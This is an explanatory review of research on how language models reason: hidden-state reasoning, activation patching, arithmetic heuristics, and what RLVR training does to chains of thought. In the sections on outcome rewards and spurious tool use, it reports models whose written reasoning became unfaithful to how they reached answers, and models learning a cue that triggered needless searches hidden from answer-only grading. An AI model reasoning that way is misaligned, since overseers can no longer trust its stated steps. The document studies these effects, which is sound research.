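### Reasoning in hidden states

Some experimental models reason without writing words. One method, Coconut, feeds the final layer's activations (the last hidden state) back into the network as its next input. Another, CODI, trains a model to match the hidden states of a model that writes its steps. Either would process the pencil problem as a series of lists of numbers, so there would be no sentences to delete.

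Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied six-step versions of both, built on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They set one hidden state at a time to zero and let the model continue. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed less than 10%. Some steps, often those in the middle, mattered much more than others.

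They also measured how a change at each step affected the later ones. In models that wrote their reasoning, the strongest effect was usually on the next step, so the steps formed something close to a chain. In the hidden-state models, effects often skipped several steps, and an early step could directly affect the last one. As with corrupted text, some answers may have changed because an all-zero state is unusual, rather than because the step's content was lost.

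On yes-or-no questions, scoring "yes" and "no" in a fixed answer template suggested that the model settled on one early, but a separate readout from its hidden states showed substantial support for both until the last step. The point at which a model appears to commit to an answer can therefore depend on how researchers measure it, which is also a reason for caution about the commitment boundary.

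### When a network implements an algorithm

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Let Y be the output, x and x′ two inputs, and M the activations of one component. The effect that passes through M is

Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)).

The input stays at x, but the component takes the value it would have had with x′. A large change in the output shows that the output depends on this component, but not what the component computes.

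Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, sets a condition for saying that a network implements an algorithm. One algorithm for the pencil problem first calculates the number of pencils in boxes and then adds the loose ones. The intermediate value is 204 for 17 boxes of 12 and 9 loose pencils, and 50 for 5 boxes of 10 and 3 loose pencils. If we replace the 204 with 50 in the first calculation, the algorithm returns 59, which is not the answer to either problem.

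The network implements this algorithm if some part of its activations plays the role of the intermediate value. Copying that part from the second run into the first must also produce 59, and the same kind of copying must match the algorithm's result for every pair of problems. With a longer algorithm, this must hold for every intermediate variable. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test has the same form and uses the activations at a written step as the intermediate value.

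Tests of this kind can more easily rule out an algorithm than identify the one a model uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares several explanations of how models decide which of two quantities is larger. According to the paper, its methods cannot exclude exact calculation, and a model may contain both exact calculation and heuristics (simpler rules that often give the right answer).

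### How models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good test case because the correct algorithm is known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used patching to find out how four models, including Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's activations with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much this lowered the probability of 158 and raised the probability of 38.

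Nikankin and colleagues found that a small set of components reproduced 96% of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic performance, by their measure. In the layers that produced the answer, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. They concluded that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

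Several rough heuristics can together give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. Switching off all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer.

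Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that they had found separate paths for coarse and fine calculation, according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026). For 204 + 9, the coarse path might place the sum near 210 while the fine path computes the last digit, 3, which together give 213.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining rotations, like moving the hand of a clock. To add 9 to 204 on a dial with ten positions, the hand starts at 4 and moves nine places to 3, the last digit of 213.

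These accounts may be compatible. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a recent finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which identify the answer only in combination. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 3 could be responding to one position on the period-10 circle. A mechanism can therefore consist of many partial rules and still be general.

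Naganna and colleagues tested whether the heuristics depend on surface content. They gave three Llama models the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. Llama 3 8B got 97% of the multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words, but many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. When the model failed with symbols but succeeded in another format, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

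They infer that the formats use the same circuit in different states. The shared neurons clearly affect the answer in each format, but correcting the answer by patching doesn't show where the error began. In the layers they patched, the successful run's activations already contain much of the correct answer, so copying them could fix an error from an earlier layer, such as a misread operation.

### Whether heuristics are spurious correlations

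A heuristic is a spurious correlation only if it can stop holding when circumstances change. The rules in the subtraction example cannot, because 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180 and ends in 8 whatever the training text was like. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* describes models that learn multiplication through increasingly complex shortcuts instead of the standard algorithm. Some such shortcuts are always valid, since the last digit of a product, for instance, depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

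A model that compared quantities by choosing the larger number would correctly rank 5 kilometres above 3 kilometres, but would wrongly rank 500 metres above 3 kilometres. It would be relying on a spurious correlation, because the larger number reliably goes with the larger quantity only when the units are the same.

A collection of valid heuristics can still fail on inputs that none of them cover. A model with neurons for every range of results up to 1,000 may have none for results near 4,000, while the addition method taught in schools works for numbers of any length. A distribution shift toward larger numbers would then reduce accuracy even though every learned association still held. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers up to about 1,000, so their results do not show where accuracy would fall.

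Within that range, missing heuristics did not explain the errors. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons together supported the right answer slightly less. Some did not activate when they should have, or raised the probability of the right answer too little.

The model's wrong answers could help to distinguish these faults from a broken association. A broken association should make the model favour the answer that the association predicts, whereas a weak or missing heuristic should leave it choosing among answers that fit the remaining heuristics. If the remainder rule failed in the earlier example, the model might answer 168 or 178, but would be unlikely to answer 163.

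### Sparser activity on unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers look for signs of distribution shift in the network as a whole. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied models answering without writing any reasoning, and examined the last hidden state before the answer. One of their measures is the share of total squared activation in the largest 10% of that state's values. A high share means the activation is sparse, or concentrated in a few values.

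Activity became sparser with harder maths problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions, prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer text. The pattern was noisy for individual questions but consistent across datasets. Not all of these changes clearly move a question further from the training data, though. Adding wrong options, for example, also makes a question harder.

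Jin and colleagues controlled familiarity by training models from scratch on facts generated by artificial rules. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 1.34 billion parameters, after 2,000 training steps.

| Test facts | Accuracy | Activation in the largest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 83% | 46.11% |
| New, in-distribution | 63% | 46.39% |
| New, out-of-distribution | 34% | 46.70% |

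The differences in sparsity go in the expected direction but are tiny compared with the differences in accuracy. Smaller models showed no clear pattern.

The evidence that unfamiliar or harder inputs make activity sparser is partly causal, because some experiments changed the input while keeping the question the same. But Jin and colleagues did not vary sparsity directly to see whether accuracy changed, so the evidence that sparsity contributes to errors is only correlational. The sparser activity and the errors could both result from the model's failure to recognise a familiar pattern.

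Their training curves also suggest that sparsity alone does not determine accuracy. The largest 5% of the numbers held about 27.5% of the activation at the start of training. This share rose to nearly 32%, then fell back to about 28%. Accuracy was around 10% at the start and 75% at the end, although sparsity was almost the same. Testing this directly would be difficult because the model calculates its next word from the last hidden state, and making that state less sparse would also change the information in it.

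## What further training changes

Further training might replace an association from pre-training with sounder reasoning, or raise accuracy while leaving the association in place. To investigate which happens, Fu and colleagues compared versions of five models on six arithmetic, maths and logic tasks, using the causal graphs that they infer from corrupted steps and false hints. The effects in the table are R-ATEs averaged over the tasks, and all figures except the number of causal chains are percentages.

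| What changed | Model | Accuracy | Causal chains | Effect of steps | Effect of a false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight solved examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | 57 → 59 | 2 → 3 | 40.3 → 47.3 | 16.2 → 10.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral-7B | 31 → 30 | 3 → 0 | 39.9 → 32.4 | 36.9 → 39.4 |
| Preference training | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 30 → 28 | 0 → 1 | 32.4 → 30.1 | 39.4 → 19.7 |
| Distillation instead of ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B | 76 → 84 | 3 → 3 | Little change | 5.3 → 2.5 |
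| RLVR | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59 → 62 | 1 → 4 | 61.2 → 58.7 | 7.5 → 5.5 |

RLVR added the most causal chains, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it strengthens causal reasoning while the other methods do little or make it worse. However, the averages hide differences between tasks. Solved examples reduced the average effect of false hints on GPT-3.5, but only because the effect on addition fell from 70.8% to zero. The effect rose from 3.3% to 32.9% on the logic task ProofWriter and from 4.3% to 25.2% on FOLIO. Without addition, the average effect more than doubled, from 5.3% to 11.9%.

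The Mistral results are shaky for a different reason. A false hint eliminated all of the untrained model's correct answers on addition, yet the drop was not statistically significant. That can only happen if the model had solved fewer than ten of the sums without the hint, so graphs drawn from those answers are weak evidence.

Distillation may also have had a larger effect than the count of causal chains shows. The two Qwen models share a pre-trained base, and the distilled one was less than half as sensitive to false hints as the other, a larger drop in points than RLVR produced in the smaller Qwen model. But QwQ-32B, which has the same base and learned to reason mostly through RLVR, had a causal chain on five of the six tasks, compared with three for the distilled model.

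### What RLVR did to the graphs

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a common method of RLVR. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. All the training problems were mathematical, so the three logic tasks test whether any change carries over to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

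The improvement carried over to the logic tasks, at least for hints. The average effect of a false hint on these tasks fell from 6.0% to 1.1%. In a separate run that started from the base model, before any fine-tuning, it fell from 45.1% to 5.4%. Some of this second improvement may come from the base model learning to do what a prompt asks.

On addition, by contrast, the effect of a hint on the fine-tuned model's sums rose from 7.2% before RLVR to 58.1% after 1,000 training steps, then fell to 20.4% after 2,000. The new causal chain on LogiQA depends on a small change. The hint effect fell only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but this took it below the threshold of significance and removed an arrow from the graph.

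The arrow from the steps to the answer was already there on all six tasks before training, so RLVR produced its three new chains entirely by weakening the influence of hints. The average effect of the steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. It rose on addition and fell on MATH500, ProofWriter and FOLIO. A model that had become better at repairing corrupted steps would show the same fall, so this isn't evidence that the steps mattered either less or more.

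### Irrelevant numbers

A better graph is only useful for the argument about distribution shift if it goes with better accuracy when problems change. To test this, Fu and colleagues made MATH500-Noop, a version of MATH500 modelled on the kiwi problems. GPT-4.1-mini added one or two irrelevant numerical conditions to each question. One question gives a formula for f(x) and asks for f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0), and the altered version adds "given that a = 7 and b = −5", although neither letter appears in the formula. They measured the loss as a share of the original accuracy:

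(accuracy on MATH500 − accuracy on MATH500-Noop) / accuracy on MATH500.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RLVR reduced this loss from 39% to about 17%. A model that solved 60% of the original questions would solve about 37% of the altered ones with the larger loss and about 50% with the smaller. If GPT-4.1-mini accidentally changed the meaning of some questions, that would inflate both losses but would not explain the improvement.

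Over the same run, the number of causal chains rose from one to four. In the run from the base model, it went from zero to one, back to zero and then to two, and the loss on MATH500-Noop moved in the opposite direction each time. Pooling the two runs, Fu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.68 between changes in the number of causal chains and changes in the loss (p = 0.065).

They do not give the number of data points, but this p-value fits eight, which would be four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each run. They measured every change from the start of the run, so the two starting checkpoints have a change of zero on both measures and provide no evidence about whether the measures move together. Without those two points, the correlation might be different, and even if it stayed the same size, its p-value with six points would be about 0.14. Successive checkpoints of one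 model are also not independent, which weakens the result further.

Even a firm correlation would have a fairly plain explanation, which is that the model got better at ignoring text in the prompt that should make no difference. The chains appeared because it stopped following false hints, and the loss on MATH500-Noop fell because it stopped using irrelevant numbers. The result is little evidence on whether basing an answer on written steps helps under other kinds of shift. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not settle this either, since it is about an agent's knowledge of causes in its environment and not about the link between its steps and its answers.

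The comparison with distillation is more persuasive. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same maths problems, once with distillation and once with RLVR. The distilled model did better on MATH500, but the RLVR model did better on MATH500-Noop. In a second pair of models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, adding RLVR after distillation raised accuracy on both tests and narrowed the gap between the two scores, though a large gap remained. They infer that distillation introduces correlations that are "partially irreversible". One pair of small models is weak evidence for that, because longer or different training might have narrowed the gap further.

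### Higher accuracy without useful reasoning

RLVR rewards the final answer, so nothing in the reward requires the model to use what it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on the same starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 40 puzzles and small algorithmic tasks such as rotating a matrix. They cut the reasoning short after each token and recorded how probable the model's final answer already was. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

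CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here pₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first k of T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. CIR is close to zero if the model would have given the same answer without any reasoning.

RLVR improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Yu and colleagues also removed the stated answer from each piece of reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out from the rest, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counted as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. On one task, which required a series of changes to a matrix, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never showed an intermediate matrix.

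CIR is also biased. If a model works out the answer in the first fifth of its reasoning and spends the rest checking it, its CIR can be at most a fifth of the maximum, even if that first fifth was indispensable. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they repeated the training with models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and sufficiency had ended low, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points.

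So on many of these tasks the model learned to find the answer internally, without relying on the reasoning it wrote. The written reasoning is therefore unfaithful, but the internal computation might still follow the logical structure of the task. It might instead rely on a shortcut, and neither CIR nor sufficiency can distinguish between the two.

These results conflict mainly with Fu and colleagues' summary, not with their data. RLVR did not reliably make a 3-billion-parameter model depend more on its steps in either experiment. Fu and colleagues found the improvement with false hints, which Yu and colleagues did not test. The tasks also differ. Few people or small models can solve a competition-style maths problem without intermediate steps, whereas a network may well learn to rotate a small matrix in a single pass.

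What a model writes before its answer, and whether it uses that reasoning, depends a good deal on the details of its training. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and sufficiency had both ended near zero. Before RLVR, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the answers. With 64 examples, CIR after RLVR was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets of examples. Adding CIR or sufficiency to the reward improved both measures without any expert examples and kept accuracy about the same.

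### Replacing events with letters

Gui and Ji use a more direct method, which removes the surface content. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each training problem and its solution, replacing every event or entity with a placeholder, guided by two or three human-corrected examples. A program then swaps the placeholders for randomly chosen capital letters. The problem about Fae might become "Every K is a B. No B is R. T is a K." Gui and Ji then train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the results. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the test problems in the same way, so the final score depends on both models.

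The table shows accuracy in per cent on PrOntoQA after training with written reasoning.

| Training | Familiar | Nonsense words | Contrary to common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original words | 99.5 | 79.0 | 70.75 |
| 100 examples, random letters | 87.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 |
| All examples, original words | 100 | 83.75 | 74.0 |
| All examples, random letters | 99.5 | 96.75 | 93.0 |

More ordinary training data barely improved accuracy on problems with contrary content. When the model trained on answers alone, more data lowered that accuracy from 61.5% to 58.0%. We would expect this if the training problems all contain the same association.

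With random letters and all the examples, accuracy was 19 points higher on problems that contradict common sense and only slightly lower on familiar ones. With 100 examples, accuracy on familiar problems fell by 12 points. Gui and Ji write that such losses are "consistently within 3%", which is true of their results with full data but not of the result with 100 examples. With 100 examples, the method raises overall accuracy only if at least half of the problems contradict common sense, compared with about 3% when all the examples are used.

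The 12-point loss may have occurred because the first model could use familiar content as a cue, which the letters removed. Errors in the rewriting probably did not cause it, because the same rewriting step lowered the score by only half a point with full data. If the first model did rely on that cue, 99.5% overstated what it had learned, and 87.5% is closer to how well a model can learn the logic from 100 examples.

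On CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, letters raised accuracy on familiar questions from 68.0% to 76.0% with 100 training examples but lowered it from 95.4% to 93.1% with the full training data. GPT-4o had shown no gap between familiar and contrary content on this benchmark, so there was less bias to remove. The gain with 100 examples may occur because letters make problems look more alike, so a model needs fewer of them to learn the common pattern.

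The method relies on the prompt containing everything that matters, but most questions outside logic exercises leave some of it out. Suppose every bachelor in a village owns a dog, and Sam is an unmarried man from the village. It follows that Sam owns a dog. If "bachelor" becomes K and "unmarried man" becomes R, the conclusion no longer follows, because it depended on what the words mean. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may suppress useful context and needs more guidance where it is unclear what counts as a separate event.

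A gentler remedy would keep real words but assign them to roles at random, as PrOntoQA does in its false worlds. The model would then learn that common sense is unreliable in this kind of exercise, but could still use it elsewhere. But it might also learn to recognise the exercise by its format and keep making the same mistake in other settings.

### Training on explicit causal graphs

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) train models to write out the causal structure before answering. Each training example contains a question, a list of its variables and the arrows between them, reasoning that refers to this graph, and the answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the examples from CLadder questions, and the researchers kept those whose answers matched the official ones. They expanded 6,357 examples to 25,368 by listing the variables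 and arrows in different orders.

They compared this with the best prompting method for each model, and with fine-tuning on only the same questions and answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on CLadder.

| | Prompting | Trained on answers | Trained on graphs, steps and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3 | 74.9 | 92.4 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 52.3 | 69.6 | 72.5 |
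| Mistral-7B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 92.8 |

Li and colleagues credit the graphs for the difference between the last two columns. But the models trained on answers had no written reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the graphs and how much comes from working in steps.

The training and test questions also came from the same generator. Li and colleagues used different stories and graphs for training and testing, but Clarke and colleagues had found regularities in the wording of CLadder questions that recur across stories, and their own fine-tuned models also scored above 94%. Tests from other sources are more informative, and the gains on them are small. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph, rose from 52.4% to 55.7%, or about seven more correct answers out of 212. Its accuracy on HaluEval,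 which tests whether a model can spot false or unsupported statements, rose from 51.7% to 54.9%, where giving the same verdict every time would score 50%.

Training on answers alone lowered Llama's scores on both of these tests, to 49.1% and 45.0%. Training with the structure written out prevented this drop, but it is much less clear whether it taught the model something general about causes.

### Front-door adjustment

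Some researchers try to correct a model's answers without changing its weights, using a formula from causal statistics called front-door adjustment. The formula estimates the effect of one variable on another when a hidden confounder affects both. It requires a third variable that carries the whole effect and that the confounder does not influence directly.

Suppose half of a population takes a pill that prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Wealth, which nobody has recorded, affects both who takes the pill and who has a stroke. Of those who take the pill, 80% have low blood pressure, compared with 20% of those who don't. Among those who take it, 90% of people with low blood pressure and 50% of people with high blood pressure avoid a stroke. Among those who don't, the figures are 50% and 10%. Overall, 82% of those who take the pill avoid a stroke, compared with 18% of those who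 don't.

Most of this difference comes from wealth. Holding pill-taking fixed, low blood pressure raises the chance of avoiding a stroke by 40 points. The pill makes low blood pressure 60 points more common, so its own effect is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 points, instead of the 64 that a simple comparison suggests. The general formula, with Q for the pill, C for blood pressure and A for the outcome, is

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c | Q) Σ_q P(A | c, q) P(q).

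In a language model, Q is the question, C the chain of thought and A the answer, and the hidden confounder is the bias left by pre-training. Neither requirement clearly holds. One is that the chain of thought carries the whole effect of the question, but the model can still read the question when it answers, and Gui and Ji point out that this condition often fails. The bias can also influence the chain of thought directly, because the biased network writes it. A model that accepts "No birds are cows" because it is true may do so in its reasoning steps as well as in its answer.

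Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, use a conditional version of the formula for questions that come with documents. This version allows the documents to influence both the question and the chain of thought, but it removes neither difficulty.

One procedure samples 30 chains of thought and picks five that represent the main lines of reasoning. It then swaps important names in the documents for false ones and runs the model again. An answer scores well if the altered documents lead to similar reasoning but a different answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to find an actress's middle name. Three of the five chains picked the wrong cast member and answered "Jaret", so a majority vote would have been wrong. The procedure correctly chose "Marie".

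For this score, Zhao and colleagues use the share of chains whose answer changes when the documents do, whereas the formula calls for the probability of an answer. Their measure is a sensible test of whether the model is reading the documents or relying on memory, but it could work even if the front-door argument were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the procedure got 40.6% of answers exactly right across four datasets, compared with 36.3% for a majority vote and 37.9% for an earlier method that used the standard formula. On science questions, its advantage over the majority vote grew from about 2 percentage points to 5.5 when the researchers added irrelevant text to the documents.

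### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 for roughly the view that RLVR can only select among things a model already does, so the limits of pre-training remain the limits of the finished model. Their evidence was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR often improves this score when k is small but not when k is very large. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and is almost certain to do so in 1,024. Raising the chance per attempt to 50% would be a great practical improvement, but at 1,024 attempts both models would count as able to solve the problem.

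To show that further training can teach a model a new strategy, researchers need problems that the original model fails however often it tries. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports results on a family of synthetic puzzles built to require new strategies. Qwen3-4B solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After RLVR in stages, it solved all 100 test puzzles. The training used 742 puzzles of the same kind, so the result doesn't show whether the strategy is useful on other kinds of problems.

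Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a string-rewriting game, so they knew exactly what the pre-training data contained. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another might let it replace "bc" with "a". The pre-training data contained only single steps of this kind, or the same steps in reverse. In RLVR, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol, and the reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

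Solving the harder problems one step at a time took more than the limit of 256 tokens. The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 hardest in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with RLVR could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". This replacement follows from the two rules above, but the pre-training data contained no examples of it.

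Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B had to simplify logical circuits. After RLVR, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the single-step method, and every solution used at least one valid combined step. It had never needed one of the simplifications in training, but applied it correctly on seven of the nine circuits where it was relevant.

These procedures are new by any ordinary standard, but the pre-trained model already had every rule it needed and lacked only the room to write out the solution within the length limit. RLVR taught it to compress what it could already do, not to solve a problem for which it lacked the rules. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead varies the number of operations, in a controlled design that defines what counts as out-of-distribution before the results are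 known. Pre-training covers problems with 2 to 10 operations. The tests include problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solves, and problems with 15 to 20, which it almost never solves.

The abilities RLVR can build also depend on pre-training. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often reducing steps followed one another in the pre-training data. Models that had seen many such steps, but rarely in sequence, hardly ever learned to combine them. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a comparable dependence in existing models. They gave Qwen2.5 models complete descriptions of causal graphs with ten variables and asked for probabilities at each of Pearl's three levels. For models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, RLVR beat fine-tuning on answers when the training and test levels differed. It also reduced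 mistakes such as confusing an intervention with an observation.

The 3-billion-parameter model got no such benefit. It rarely reasoned successfully before RLVR, and afterwards it wrote the answer without reasoning first. Lu and colleagues conclude that RLVR needs a model that is already right some of the time. This also suggests caution about the experiments by Fu and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, because their main results come from a model of the same size and family.

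### Rewards that teach new shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues used the rewriting game to compare RLVR with a simpler method that trains the model to imitate only the successful attempts. Models trained with RLVR made few invalid rewrites, even though RLVR does not penalise bad steps directly, while those trained with the simpler method made many.

Unlike imitation of successful attempts, GRPO also uses the failed ones. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and 4 succeed. An invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Imitating the successes teaches the model the step. GRPO makes the step less likely because it appears in 75% of the failures but only 50% of the successes. This happens even though the reward never identifies the step as invalid.

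This protection disappears when a shortcut usually succeeds or carries no penalty. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with web search and Python tools on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. In one run, every factual question began with an irrelevant label, "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". They then put the label on school arithmetic problems, which do not call for a search. The model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so marking only the answers would hardly have revealed the extra searches.

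The model had acquired this spurious correlation in reinforcement learning, not pre-training, although the meaning of the label seems to have helped. When the factual questions carried labels that suggested programming, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. Labels on the maths problems did not lead to needless use of Python. During training, the model got much better at factual questions but hardly improved at maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a misleading cue for a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well.

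To fix this, they had another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted from the reward when it was not. Searches on the labelled arithmetic problems fell to 0.2%, and accuracy rose to 92.8%. This worked because someone had already identified needless searching as the fault. A reward of this kind would not correct a shortcut that the judge had not been instructed to check for.
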